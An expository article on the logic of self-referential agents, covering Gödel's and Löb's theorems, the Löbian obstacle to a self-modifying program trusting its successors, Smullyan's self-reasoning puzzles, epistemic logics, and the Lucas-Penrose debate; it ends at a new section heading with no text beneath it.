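# Self-Referential Agents: Logic, Models of the Mind and AI Safety

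## What is a self-referential agent, and what logic is needed to study one?

A self-referential agent is a reasoner whose beliefs or decisions concern its own reasoning, including reasoning it will do later or delegate to something it builds. Logicians have used such agents as models of minds. Since 2013, AI safety researchers have studied them to learn when a system that can change itself has grounds to trust its future versions. Both lines of work rest on a small body of logic, most of which goes back to results by Kurt Gödel in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1955.

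A program controls a valve in a chemical plant. It opens the valve only after proving, from a fixed list of axioms about arithmetic and the plant, that opening is safe. An engineer offers to replace the program with a new version that has the same axioms and follows the same rule, but searches for proofs a hundred times faster. Should the program agree?

The program can't judge the new version by working through everything it will do, because the new version will find proofs that the old one would never have reached. It has to reason from the new version's rule, which is to open the valve only after proving that opening is safe. If whatever the new version proves is true, the valve will open only when that is safe. To approve the replacement, the program would therefore have to prove that the new version's proofs can be trusted. Since both versions have the same axioms, this means proving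 that whatever follows from its own axioms is true.

Löb's theorem implies that the program cannot do this, even though it looks like a very small requirement for a competent reasoner. AI safety researchers call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. The set-up is plausible. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that one can already give a theorem-prover its own source code and request proofs about that code.

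An agent is anything that chooses actions based on conclusions it reaches. Its successor is the later version of itself, or the new agent, that its action brings about. The valve program has a successor whether the engineer replaces it or it just keeps running and learns more. An agent has self-trust if it is justified in relying on conclusions that it or an equally strong successor will reach later. A program with a built-in instruction to accept every upgrade relies on its successors but doesn't have self-trust, because it has no argument for relying on them.

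### Theories and coded proofs

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms and rules for proving statements. The theories that matter here are axiomatizable, so a mechanical procedure can decide whether any given statement is an axiom, and can therefore also check proofs. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has a few axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if a property holds of 0, and passes from each number to the next, it holds of every number. The set theory ZFC is much stronger and suffices for practically all ordinary mathematics.

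A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, and the valve program needs it because a consistent theory may still prove that a dangerous valve is safe.

PA is about numbers, but Gödel found a way to use it to state facts about proofs by giving each text a number. Suppose the symbol "0" gets the number 1 and the symbol "=" gets the number 2. Then the text "0=0" can have the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, where each prime marks a place in the text and its exponent marks the symbol in that place. The second symbol of a text is an equals sign exactly when 9 divides the code and 27 does not, so a fact about the text can be stated as a fact about division. Proofs are finite lists of statements, so they get codes as well, and "n is the code of a proof of the statement with code m" becomes a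 long but ordinary relation between two numbers. The choice of scheme hardly matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, it only needs to provide a mechanical way to convert texts to numbers and back.

For a fixed theory T, the notation □P stands for the arithmetical statement "some number is the code of a proof of P in T", or "P is provable". This statement contains the code number of P, not P itself. It is also distinct from the fact that T proves P, which is a fact about T, seen from outside. If T proves P, then T also proves □P, because a particular proof exists and can be checked by a calculation in T. If T does not prove P, then □P is false, but no calculation in T can establish this, because it would have to rule out infinitely many candidate codes.

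### Programs and sentences that contain their own description

The valve program is supposed to reason about its own code, so it needs a description of that code. This seems at first to lead to a regress, because a program that contained a copy of its full text would need another copy inside that one, and so on without end.

Programmers avoid the regress with a quine, a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own source code. Here is a short one in the language Python:

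`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The part between the quotation marks is data, a template of the whole program with a hole at `%r`. The instruction at the end fills the hole with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which is exactly the line above. A program that can build its own text this way can also feed it to a search for proofs instead of printing it. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that for any computable task that takes a program's description as input, some program carries out that task on its own description.

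Sentences allow the same construction, and the result is the diagonal lemma. Let A(x) be any formula with one open place, for example "the statement with code x is not provable". The lemma guarantees a sentence D such that T proves

D ↔ A(code of D).

We can build D using the operation at the centre of the proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma*, which is putting the name of a number into the open place of a formula. This operation is mechanical, so its effect on codes can be expressed in arithmetic. Let sub(n, m) be the code of the sentence obtained by putting the number m into the formula with code n. Let B(x) be the formula A(sub(x, x)), let k be the code of B(x), and let D be B(k). By the definition of B, D is A(sub(k, k)). Since k is the code of B(x), putting k into the formula with code k gives B(k), which is D. So sub(k, k) is D's own code, and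 D holds if and only if A holds of that code. The formula B corresponds to the quine's instruction and the number k to its data.

The lemma shows that D is provably equivalent to the statement that D has the property A. The two must therefore have the same truth value, but the lemma doesn't establish that they have the same meaning. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the common description of D, as a sentence that says of itself that it has the property A, is too strong. The theorems below need only the equivalence.

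### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is proved by applying the lemma to "is not provable", which gives a sentence that T can neither prove nor refute. Let ⊥ be a plain falsehood, such as 0 = 1. The second theorem concerns the sentence ¬□⊥, "no proof of ⊥ exists", which expresses that T is consistent.

The exact statement in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes on logic and computability, has four hypotheses. T is consistent. T is axiomatizable. T can represent the substitution that the diagonal lemma uses. And the formula for "provable" satisfies three provability conditions, for all statements P and Q:

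- **Condition 1.** If T proves P, then T proves □P.
- **Condition 2.** T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- **Condition 3.** T proves □P → □□P.

Under these hypotheses, T does not prove ¬□⊥.

Condition 1 holds because a particular proof can be checked by calculation. Condition 2 holds because joining a proof of P to a proof of "if P then Q" and adding Q as the last line gives a proof of Q. Condition 3 is Condition 1 stated as a theorem of T itself. It is the laborious one to verify, taking about a dozen pages for PA.

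PA and ZFC each meet all the hypotheses if it is consistent. The standard proofs also work for theories somewhat weaker than PA. A version of the theorem exists for Q, a very weak arithmetic without induction, but logicians dispute whether the relevant sentence of Q expresses consistency.

In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser defined a nonstandard notion of provability, on which a statement is provable if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code refutes it. If T is consistent, exactly the same statements are provable in Rosser's sense as in the ordinary sense. But the theorem fails for Rosser's notion, as Halbach and Visser, among others, note in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), and T easily proves its own consistency in Rosser's sense. Adopting this notion probably wouldn't solve an agent's problem, though. In a consistent theory it satisfies Condition 1, so it must break at least one of the other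 conditions, or the theorem would apply. An agent that reasoned with it would therefore lose either the general principle that it can combine two of its proofs into a third, or the general principle that it can prove that what it has proved is provable. It would need both principles to reason about a successor's proofs.

The theorem matters mainly because it implies that no theory weaker than T can prove T consistent. A proof of T's consistency inside T would not be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorem does not rule out proofs that use principles T lacks. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA using a form of induction that extends beyond the ordinary numbers and that PA itself cannot justify.

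### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence "expressing its own provability", the opposite of Gödel's sentence, is provable. The diagonal lemma yields such a sentence H, for which T proves H ↔ □H. Either answer seems consistent, since H is true if it is provable and false if it isn't. Georg Kreisel replied a year later that the answer depends on how one writes "provable" as a formula, and gave contrived formulas that produced each answer. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that H is provable for any formula meeting suitable conditions, and credited the general form of the result to a suggestion by the paper's anonymous referee, who was Henkin.

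The general form is Löb's theorem: if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. The theorem places the same conditions on T and □ as Gödel's second theorem. It answers Henkin's question, because T proves □H → H by the construction of H and therefore proves H.

To prove this, we assume that T proves □P → P. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if the statement with code x is provable, then P" gives a sentence S that can be read informally as "if I am provable, then P". T proves each of the following lines.

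1. S ↔ (□S → P), by the diagonal lemma.
2. S → (□S → P), which is one half of line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → P)), from line 2 by Condition 1.
4. □S → □(□S → P), from line 3 by Condition 2.
5. □S → (□□S → □P), from line 4 by Condition 2 again.
6. □S → □□S, by Condition 3.
7. □S → □P, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □P → P, by assumption.
9. □S → P, from lines 7 and 8.
10. S, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
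11. □S, from line 10 by Condition 1.
12. P, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any P and show that a proof of S would yield a proof of P. The assumption is used only at line 8, to get from "P is provable" to "P". Line 9 is equivalent to S, so T has proved S. S is therefore provable, and P follows.

This proof may seem suspicious, and its reasoning does have the same form as a paradox that Löb also set down, again at the referee's suggestion. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". Suppose B is true. Then, by what B states, A is true. We have shown that if B is true then A is true, which is what B states, so B is true. Therefore A is true, whatever A is. The logician Haskell Curry had published a paradox of this family in 1942. Since the argument proves every sentence, something must have gone wrong. Replacing "true" with "provable" gives a valid proof of Löb's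 theorem, because we can no longer move from "P is provable" to P without an extra assumption. We have to assume that step for the particular P in question, and by Löb's theorem a system can prove this assumption only if it can prove P itself.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is ⊥. The statement ¬□⊥, which expresses T's consistency, is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. So if T proves its own consistency, it proves □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem it then proves ⊥, so T is inconsistent.

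One can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which some people find more intuitive. Suppose T proves □P → P but does not prove P. Then the theory obtained by adding ¬P to T as an axiom is consistent. This enlarged theory also proves ¬□P, from ¬P and □P → P. ¬□P means that T does not prove P, which is equivalent to the enlarged theory being consistent. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, which contradicts the second incompleteness theorem.

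The laws governing the box are regular enough that logicians study it by itself, in a system called provability logic, or GL. Its characteristic axiom is Löb's theorem stated inside the theory, □(□P → P) → □P. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures everything PA can prove about its own provability in terms of the box and the ordinary connectives. Unlike PA, GL is decidable, so a computer can settle any question in this fragment. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that any sentence that refers to itself only from inside a box is provably equivalent to one that doesn't refer to itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes. For example, Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the consistency statement ¬□⊥, and the sentence S in the proof above is equivalent to □P → P.

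The results above concern proofs of any length, but similar results can apply to real programs, which have limited memory and time. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs below a length limit, provided the limit grows fast enough with the size of the problem.

### The soundness schema

The valve program's goal was to show that whatever its axioms prove is true. The natural way to write this is the soundness schema, which consists of the statement □P → P for every P. A single sentence "everything T proves is true" can't replace the schema, because it would need a formula for "true", and Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent theory of this strength can define truth for its own language. If T had a truth formula, the formula would satisfy the three conditions and T would prove "if P is true, then P" for every P, so by Löb's theorem T would prove every P.

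T proves an instance □P → P of the schema exactly when it already proves P. If T proves P, it trivially proves that any statement implies P, so it proves □P → P. If T does not prove P, then by Löb's theorem it does not prove □P → P either. T can therefore prove its own reliability only on statements it already proves, where the extra result adds nothing.

Goodstein's theorem shows how strange this is. It says that certain sequences of whole numbers, many of which grow enormous at first, all eventually reach 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove it. The statement "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds" is true simply because Goodstein's theorem holds, but PA cannot prove that statement, even if we have no doubts about PA.

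The philosopher Graham Priest, writing in Inference (2021), thinks logicians accept this too readily. To prove something is to establish it, so every instance of the schema seems true by the meaning of "prove", and a good set of axioms for arithmetic ought to prove such truths. Priest's remedy is a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything and modus ponens, the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", is not generally valid. Some theories of arithmetic based on this logic prove the whole schema about themselves, along with every arithmetical truth, but they also prove both Gödel's sentence and its negation. That may be acceptable to someone interested in the nature of truth, but it looks like a bad choice for the valve program, since a proof that the valve is safe would no longer exclude a proof that it isn't.

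In ordinary logic, only someone reasoning outside T can accept the schema. A mathematician who works in ZFC can define truth for statements about numbers, check that the axioms of PA are true and that its rules never lead from truth to falsehood, and conclude that every instance of the schema for PA holds. This reasoning is legitimate, but it requires knowing more than that the theory is consistent. For example, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a theory that, by Gödel's second theorem, is consistent if PA is. The new theory even proves its own inconsistency, since any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in the larger theory. Someone who believed this theory's theorems because it was consistent would therefore believe something false.

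The outside observer is in the same position one level up. Gödel argued in a 1951 lecture that anyone who sees that a set of axioms is correct also sees that it is consistent, which the axioms themselves don't prove. One can add this insight as a new axiom. *The Unprovability of Consistency* applies this process to ZFC. Adding the statement that ZFC is consistent gives a stronger theory, which is sound if ZFC is, but which cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the statement that this new theory is consistent gives another theory with the same limit. One can combine infinitely many such theories into one and start again, but each resulting theory still cannot prove its own consistency. Similarly, adding the soundness schema for the old theory gives a new theory that proves the old one is sound but cannot prove the same of itself. So a valve program with the stronger axioms could approve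 a replacement with the weaker ones, but the engineer's replacement has the same axioms as the program it is meant to replace.

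## Do self-referring reasoners describe minds, human or artificial?

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself and three conditions on the box □, so it works for any reading of □ that meets those conditions, not just "provable". If □P means "this person believes P" or "this machine knows P", the theorems about arithmetic become theorems about minds that meet the conditions.

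The logician Raymond M. Smullyan translated a theory's theorems into a reasoner's beliefs in *Logicians who reason about themselves* (1986), and developed the idea in a book of puzzles, *Forever Undecided*. He writes BP for "the reasoner believes P, or will believe it at some time". An inconsistent theory corresponds to a reasoner who sooner or later believes ⊥.

### Smullyan's reasoners

Smullyan grades reasoners by how much they know about their own reasoning. Each type has all the abilities of the types above it in this list:

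- Type 1: she believes every tautology (a statement true by its logical form alone), and she believes Q whenever she believes both P and P → Q.
- Type 2: she knows that she draws such conclusions. For all P and Q, she believes B(P → Q) → (BP → BQ).
- Type 3: she notices her own beliefs. Whenever she believes P, she also believes BP.
- Type 4: she knows that she notices them. For every P, she believes BP → BBP.

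A type 4 reasoner meets all three provability conditions. Smullyan didn't define a type 5, because a type 4 reasoner already knows that she is of type 4. She can therefore prove about herself whatever we can prove about all such reasoners by propositional logic, and this can lead her into contradiction.

On an imaginary island, every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A type 4 reasoner who believes these rules visits the island, and a native tells her, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k be the statement that he is a knight, and Bk the statement that she believes k. By the rules, he is a knight exactly when his statement is true, so the visitor believes k ↔ ¬Bk, which is Gödel's sentence with belief in place of proof.

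Suppose she also believes that she is consistent and will remain so. She reasons as follows.

1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe his statement, so I will believe that I don't believe he is a knight.
2. I will also notice my own belief, so I will believe that I do believe he is a knight.
3. These two beliefs contradict each other, so I will be inconsistent.
4. But I will never be inconsistent. So I will never believe that he is a knight.
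5. He told me exactly that, so his statement is true and he is a knight.

She now believes that he is a knight, and she notices that she believes it. That makes his statement false, so she concludes that he is not a knight. Because she trusted her own consistency, she now believes both k and ¬k and is inconsistent.

If she has no opinion about her consistency, she gets only as far as step 3, where she concludes that if she is consistent, he is a knight. If she is in fact consistent and the rules of the island hold, she never comes to believe that he is a knight, so his statement is true and he is a knight. A bystander who knows that she is consistent can work this out, but she can't.

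She could also escape the contradiction by no longer believing the rules of the island. Smullyan admits that most of us would do this in her place. This escape isn't available in Peano arithmetic, because the axioms themselves prove, by the diagonal lemma, that some sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability.

A reasoner can get into difficulty with much less self-knowledge than this, even if she doesn't notice any of her own beliefs. Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if she believes BP → P for every P, that is, if she thinks she never believes anything false. Suppose a conceited reasoner of type 1 hears the same statement from the native. She reasons that if he were a knave, his statement would be false, so she would come to believe he is a knight. Since she makes no mistakes, he would then be a knight, which is a contradiction. She therefore concludes that he is a knight, and her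 believing this makes his statement false. If the rules hold, he is a knave and she has made a mistake.

### Löb's theorem as a theorem about modesty

Suppose the visitor has come to the island for its mineral baths, which may cure her rheumatism. Her doctor has told her that the cure is largely psychological and will work if she believes it will. She trusts her doctor, so she believes BC → C, where C is the statement that the cure will work. This doesn't reassure her, since she has no evidence that the cure will work and no reason to expect that she will ever believe it will. Then a native tells her, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work."

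She reasons that if she ever believes he is a knight, she will believe his statement and also notice that she believes he is a knight. From these she will conclude that the cure will work, and according to her doctor, it will then work. So if she ever believes he is a knight, the cure will work. That is what he told her, so he is a knight. Since she now believes he is a knight, she also believes that the cure will work, and if her doctor was right, it does.

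This is the proof of Löb's theorem in words, with the native supplying the self-referring sentence. Smullyan calls a reasoner modest if she believes BP → P only when she believes P. By Löb's theorem, every type 4 reasoner is modest if, for each P, there is a sentence she believes is equivalent to "if I ever believe this sentence, then P".

The word "modest" is a little misleading. The theorem implies that such a reasoner never trusts her own judgment on a question while leaving the question open. But the patient started out trusting her judgment on an open question, and as a result formed a belief about the baths without any medical evidence. If she trusted herself this way on every question, she would believe everything. The same would happen to the valve program if an engineer gave it the axiom schema "whatever I prove is true", with "I" referring to the program after the change.

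A reasoner can safely believe in her own modesty, however. Any type 3 reasoner who believes she is modest really is modest, and she is also of type 4, a result that Saul Kripke, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin discovered independently. By contrast, a reasoner who has met the native from the first puzzle becomes inconsistent if she believes she is consistent. Smullyan calls a type 4 reasoner who believes she is modest a reasoner of type G, and her beliefs about her own beliefs obey the provability logic GL.

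### Why the standard logics of knowledge and belief break down

Philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists used formal logics of knowledge and belief long before Smullyan's puzzles. The usual choices are S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that neither can describe an agent that understands self-referring sentences.

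In S5, KP means "the agent knows P". The logic has three axioms and a rule:

- Distribution: K(P → Q) → (KP → KQ).
- Truth: KP → P. Only true statements can be known.
- Negative introspection: ¬KP → K¬KP. If the agent doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't know it.
- Necessitation: if the logic proves P, it also proves KP.

Distribution is Condition 2 and necessitation is Condition 1. Condition 3, KP → KKP, is missing from the list, but it follows from the axioms:

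1. ¬K¬KP → KP, which is negative introspection turned around.
2. K¬K¬KP → KKP, from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. KP → ¬K¬KP, because by the truth axiom the agent can't know a false statement, and ¬KP is false if KP is true.
4. ¬K¬KP → K¬K¬KP, by negative introspection.
5. KP → KKP, from lines 3, 4 and 2.

We can extend S5 by adding, for each statement P, a sentence S with S ↔ (KS → P) as a theorem. The extended logic then meets all the conditions for Löb's proof, so if it proves KP → P, it also proves P. But KP → P is the truth axiom, which holds for every P, so the extended logic proves every statement, including the contradiction ⊥.

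KD45 replaces the truth axiom with a weaker requirement, since beliefs can be false. The agent must merely be consistent, so BP and B¬P are never both true. KD45 also has distribution, necessitation and both kinds of introspection, with BP → BBP now an axiom. Its contradiction takes fewer steps:

1. ¬B⊥, from the consistency axiom and distribution.
2. B⊥ → ⊥, which is line 1 rewritten.
3. ⊥, from line 2 by Löb's theorem.

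An agent that obeys KD45 is much like Smullyan's visitor, who notices all her beliefs and is certain that she is consistent. The argument about KD45 does not use negative introspection, and the argument about S5 uses it only to derive KP → KKP. Ahrenbach can therefore extend the result to S4, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge, which has KP → KKP as an axiom and lacks negative introspection.

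Without the added sentences, both logics are consistent, because every axiom becomes a tautology when KP or BP is read as P. A defender of S5 could reply that the contradiction comes from the added sentences, since no formula in an ordinary modal logic refers to itself. Ahrenbach answers that people plainly understand sentences like "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", and that logicians already use self-reference to define common knowledge, as in "P is true, and everybody knows this whole statement".

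Common knowledge is a weaker example than it looks. S5 with common knowledge is consistent because the statement occurs in its own definition only as something people know. In S ↔ (KS → P), knowledge of S is the condition of an "if", and this kind of self-reference causes the trouble. Understanding a sentence also doesn't oblige anyone to accept the equivalence that goes with it. The visitor understood the native and could still have doubted the rules of the island.

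The objection is stronger if the agent can do arithmetic and treats "I know" as a property of coded sentences, because the diagonal lemma then commits it to the equivalence. In 1963 Richard Montague derived contradictions from treating knowledge and necessity this way. Many researchers responded by using modal operators like K instead. *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality* (Perlis, 1986) showed that these operators are no safer once the language allows self-reference, although remedies exist for both approaches.

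### Two repairs and what they cost

Ahrenbach proposes two logics that contain both K and B. They keep distribution, the truth axiom, the consistency of belief, necessitation for knowledge, and the principle that an agent believes whatever it knows. They drop positive and negative introspection, so an agent may believe P without believing that it believes P, and may be unaware of its own ignorance. Without positive introspection, line 6 of Löb's proof can't be derived, so the proof can't be completed.

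In place of introspection, each logic has one axiom that connects belief to knowledge. The "reasonable" logic has BP → ¬B¬KP, which means that an agent that believes P doesn't believe that it fails to know P. The "supported" logic has the weaker axiom BP → ¬K¬KP, which means that an agent that believes P doesn't know that it fails to know P. Ahrenbach rejects a stronger alternative, BP → BKP, on which agents take all their beliefs to be knowledge. Such agents would be overconfident, and the axiom would also bring back positive introspection, since agents believe whatever they know.

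Giving up introspection makes these agents more like people, who hold prejudices they don't recognise and are often unaware of how little they know. The new axioms fit people less well. Someone may believe that her lottery ticket will lose while being fully aware that she doesn't know this, but both logics rule this out. The supported logic does allow someone to believe that the shop is open while suspecting that she doesn't know it, which the reasonable logic forbids. In both logics, the agent still knows and believes every theorem of the logic and everything that follows from what it already believes.

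The repairs also have a more serious problem, because the truth axiom and necessitation produce a contradiction even without introspection. Let D be a sentence for which the logic proves D ↔ ¬KD, roughly "the agent does not know this sentence".

1. KD → D, by the truth axiom.
2. KD → ¬KD, from line 1 and the equivalence.
3. ¬KD, from line 2.
4. D, from line 3 and the equivalence.
5. KD, from line 4 by necessitation, which contradicts line 3.

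Ahrenbach defines a logic as Löb-safe if one of the ingredients of Löb's proof is missing, or if nothing requires the operator to be consistent. The two repaired logics meet this definition but become inconsistent once they contain D. The proofs that they are sound and complete rely on ordinary possible-worlds models, in which D ↔ ¬KD can't hold everywhere if the truth axiom does. The argument for inconsistency doesn't apply to belief, because no axiom guarantees that beliefs are true. So the repairs may work for belief, but they don't give a logic of knowledge for agents that understand self-reference.

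Such a logic has to give up something else. It could drop the truth axiom, but then an agent could know falsehoods, which Ahrenbach regards as contrary to the whole history of Western philosophy. Or it could restrict necessitation, so that an agent doesn't know some of the truths about its own knowledge. This second option is workable for machines.

### Does incompleteness show that minds are not machines?

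In the first island puzzle, a bystander could see that the native was a knight when the visitor could not. In *Minds, machines and Gödel*, Lucas (1961) argued that humans are in the bystander's position with respect to every possible machine. Lucas held that any machine is a concrete instance of a formal system. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a sentence it can't produce as true, which is equivalent to the statement that the sentence itself is unprovable in that system. Lucas argued that we can see this sentence is true, and he concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

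If Lucas is right, the human mind is not a computer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that people would then also be unable, even in principle, to build a machine with all human cognitive abilities.

The standard reply is that we don't see that the sentence is true. Gödel's proof shows that it is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove this too, just as the visitor could work out that the native is a knight if she is consistent. To conclude that the sentence is true, Lucas has to know that the machine is consistent. We have good grounds for thinking that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But a machine that was a serious candidate for a model of a human mind would be far more complicated and would include all the doubtful ways people reach conclusions, and nobody can certify that such a machine is consistent.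 The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

The history of logic isn't encouraging here either. Gottlob Frege was one of the most careful logicians, yet in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms on which Frege had tried to base arithmetic.

Lucas anticipated the objection. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, he accepts that people contradict themselves, but he counts their contradictions as mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would go on to assert everything. This seems right about people, but it shows only that they don't draw every conclusion from their beliefs. A programmer could write a machine that also withdraws an assumption when it finds a contradiction. And even after people correct the contradictions they notice, their remaining beliefs may still be inconsistent.

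The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose later put forward a version that starts from soundness, which *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning. I know that I am sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove this sentence, although it was supposed to capture everything I could conclude on the assumption that I am F. Therefore I am not F.

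The weak point in Penrose's argument is the premise "I know that I am sound". Smullyan would call this conceit, and the puzzle about the conceited visitor works without assuming that she is a machine. A person with an immaterial soul who believed in her own infallibility would end up with a false belief in the same way. Claiming to know my own soundness is enough to cause the problem by itself, so Penrose's contradiction can't count against the assumption that I am F.

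Gödel concluded more cautiously in his 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. He hoped for the first, but recognised that the theorem doesn't prove either one. Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that perhaps each of us is a machine but can't find out which one.

### Machines that know themselves

William Reinhardt, Timothy Carlson and Samuel Alexander studied a precise version of Benacerraf's suggestion, in the language of arithmetic plus an operator K for "I know". An agent is a knowing machine if some program lists exactly the sentences the agent knows. Its axioms include distribution, positive introspection and truthfulness (KP → P), and it knows these axioms about itself.

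Two statements about such an agent differ only in the order of their parts. Let W(e) be the set of numbers that program number e lists, and let P(x) be any statement about a number x.

- "I am some machine": K ∃e ∀x (KP(x) ↔ x is in W(e)).
- "I know which machine I am": ∃e K ∀x (KP(x) ↔ x is in W(e)).

In the first statement, the agent knows that some program lists the numbers x for which it knows P(x). In the second, there is a particular program that the agent knows lists these numbers. Similarly, someone can know that a lottery has a winner without knowing who won.

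Reinhardt proved in 1985 that the second statement contradicts the axioms. The proof uses the same idea as the sentence D from the previous section. Let P(x) be "program x does not list the number x". If the agent knows which machine it is, it knows, for a particular program e, that e lists exactly those x for which the agent knows P(x). Let D be P(e), that is, "program e does not list e". Program e lists e exactly when the agent knows D. So D is true exactly when the agent doesn't know D, and the agent knows this equivalence. Since it also knows that whatever it knows is true, it can follow the argument above through line 4 and conclude D. It then knows D, which makes D false.

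Reinhardt conjectured that the first statement is consistent with the axioms, and Carlson proved this in 2000. So there can be a machine that knows it is a machine and knows that it is truthful, but doesn't know which machine it is. Carlson's proof required deep results about ordinals, the numbers that extend counting beyond the finite. Alexander's *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) explains that the proof was difficult because Carlson's machines know their own truthfulness.

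Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, instead constructed a machine that is truthful, so KP → P holds for every P, but doesn't know that it is. For every number n, Alexander wrote down a list of axioms containing arithmetic, the laws of knowledge other than truthfulness, and the statement "what I know is exactly what program n lists". A computer can turn n into a program that lists everything that follows from these axioms. By Kleene's theorem, which lets a program work with its own description, for some n that program lists exactly what program n lists. For this n, the machine's statement about its own code is correct. Alexander then checked that the other axioms are also true, so everything that follows from the axioms is true and the machine is truthful.

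The sentence D causes no contradiction here. It is true, and the machine doesn't know it. We can prove D because we know the machine is truthful.

| | Knows it is truthful | Knows it is a machine | Knows which machine | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinhardt | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Carlson | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Alexander | no | yes | yes | yes |

Carlson's machine is a counterexample to the simplest form of the argument from incompleteness, whose conclusion is that no machine can know its own truthfulness. These results also suggest that if a person were an ideal knower of this kind, and neuroscientists gave her a complete and correct account of the program her brain runs, she could not add that account to what she knows and still know that she is always right.

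Alexander also considers groups of machines that know things about each other. If we order the machines so that there is no infinite descending chain, every machine can know the exact code of every machine, including itself, and also know that all the machines below it are truthful. If the order has an infinite descending chain and the machines also know some elementary facts about ordinals, no such group exists. An endless line of agents, each knowing that its successor is truthful, would form such a chain.

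### Hofstadter's strange loop

Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), which propose that a physical mechanism comes to have a self through self-reference.

Hofstadter defines a strange loop as a path through the levels of a system that seems to lead steadily up or down but returns to where it started. Gödel's sentence is the model case, because it is about whole numbers on one level and about itself on another.

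Hofstadter thinks something similar happens in a brain. Neurons fire at the lower level, and at a higher level their patterns of firing, which he calls symbols, stand for dogs, cups or other people. A creature with a rich enough stock of symbols also has one for itself. It acts, perceives the effects of its action, and adjusts its self-symbol, which then influences what it does next. After many years, the self-symbol is the most elaborate and entrenched one in the brain. Hofstadter identifies the "I" with this pattern, which is real as a pattern but doesn't exist in addition to the neurons.

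Only the part about arithmetic is a theorem, and it has no implications for neurons. The account of the brain is a model that doesn't depend on Gödel's work and has some empirical support. For instance, after certain strokes, patients sincerely deny that their left arm is paralysed, which makes sense if the brain keeps a representation of the body that can go wrong separately from the body itself.

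The claim that the self is a loop of Gödel's kind is a suggestive analogy, but the two loops differ in ways that seem to matter. Gödel's sentence contains an exact specification of itself, while a person's picture of herself is sketchy and partly wrong. The self-symbol is also supposed to influence behaviour, while Gödel's sentence doesn't do anything. And hardly anyone thinks Peano arithmetic has a self, although it is full of self-referring sentences. So if Hofstadter is right about what a self is, the important ingredients are perception, action and a self-model that influences both, and Gödel's theorem doesn't help explain those.

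### What the ideal reasoner leaves out

Smullyan acknowledged that the reasoners in his puzzles are far from human. There are infinitely many tautologies, and he conceded in *Forever Undecided* that someone who believes them all would need "something like immortality". A real visitor might lose interest after step 3. She would then never conclude that the native is a knight, and her belief that she is consistent would do no harm. Limited time isn't a reliable protection, though, because Critch's version of Löb's theorem applies to proofs of limited length and the island argument is short.

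Smullyan's reasoners also never forget or change their minds. BP covers everything a reasoner believes at any time, so a mathematician who believed a conjecture as a student and rejects it twenty years later counts as inconsistent. If she were a reasoner of type 1, she would then go on to believe everything. People often hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything. When they notice a contradiction, they usually drop the belief they were least sure of, but none of Smullyan's types ever drops a belief. The inconsistency described in the theorems is therefore much less damaging for a person than for a formal system.

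The assumptions about self-knowledge may be the least realistic. A type 4 reasoner notices every belief she has and knows that she notices them. People are often wrong about what they believe and why, and it would take experiments to find out how well language models can report on their own internal states. Someone with only a rough picture of her own beliefs might not be able to carry out step 2 of the island argument.

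The valve program is much closer to the ideal. It keeps every theorem it has proved, never withdraws an axiom, and can hold an exact copy of its own code. A trained neural network that makes mistakes and contradicts itself is more like a person in these respects, so the theorems apply to it directly only if someone builds a proof system into or around it.

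## Why can an AI not prove that its own future reasoning is trustworthy?

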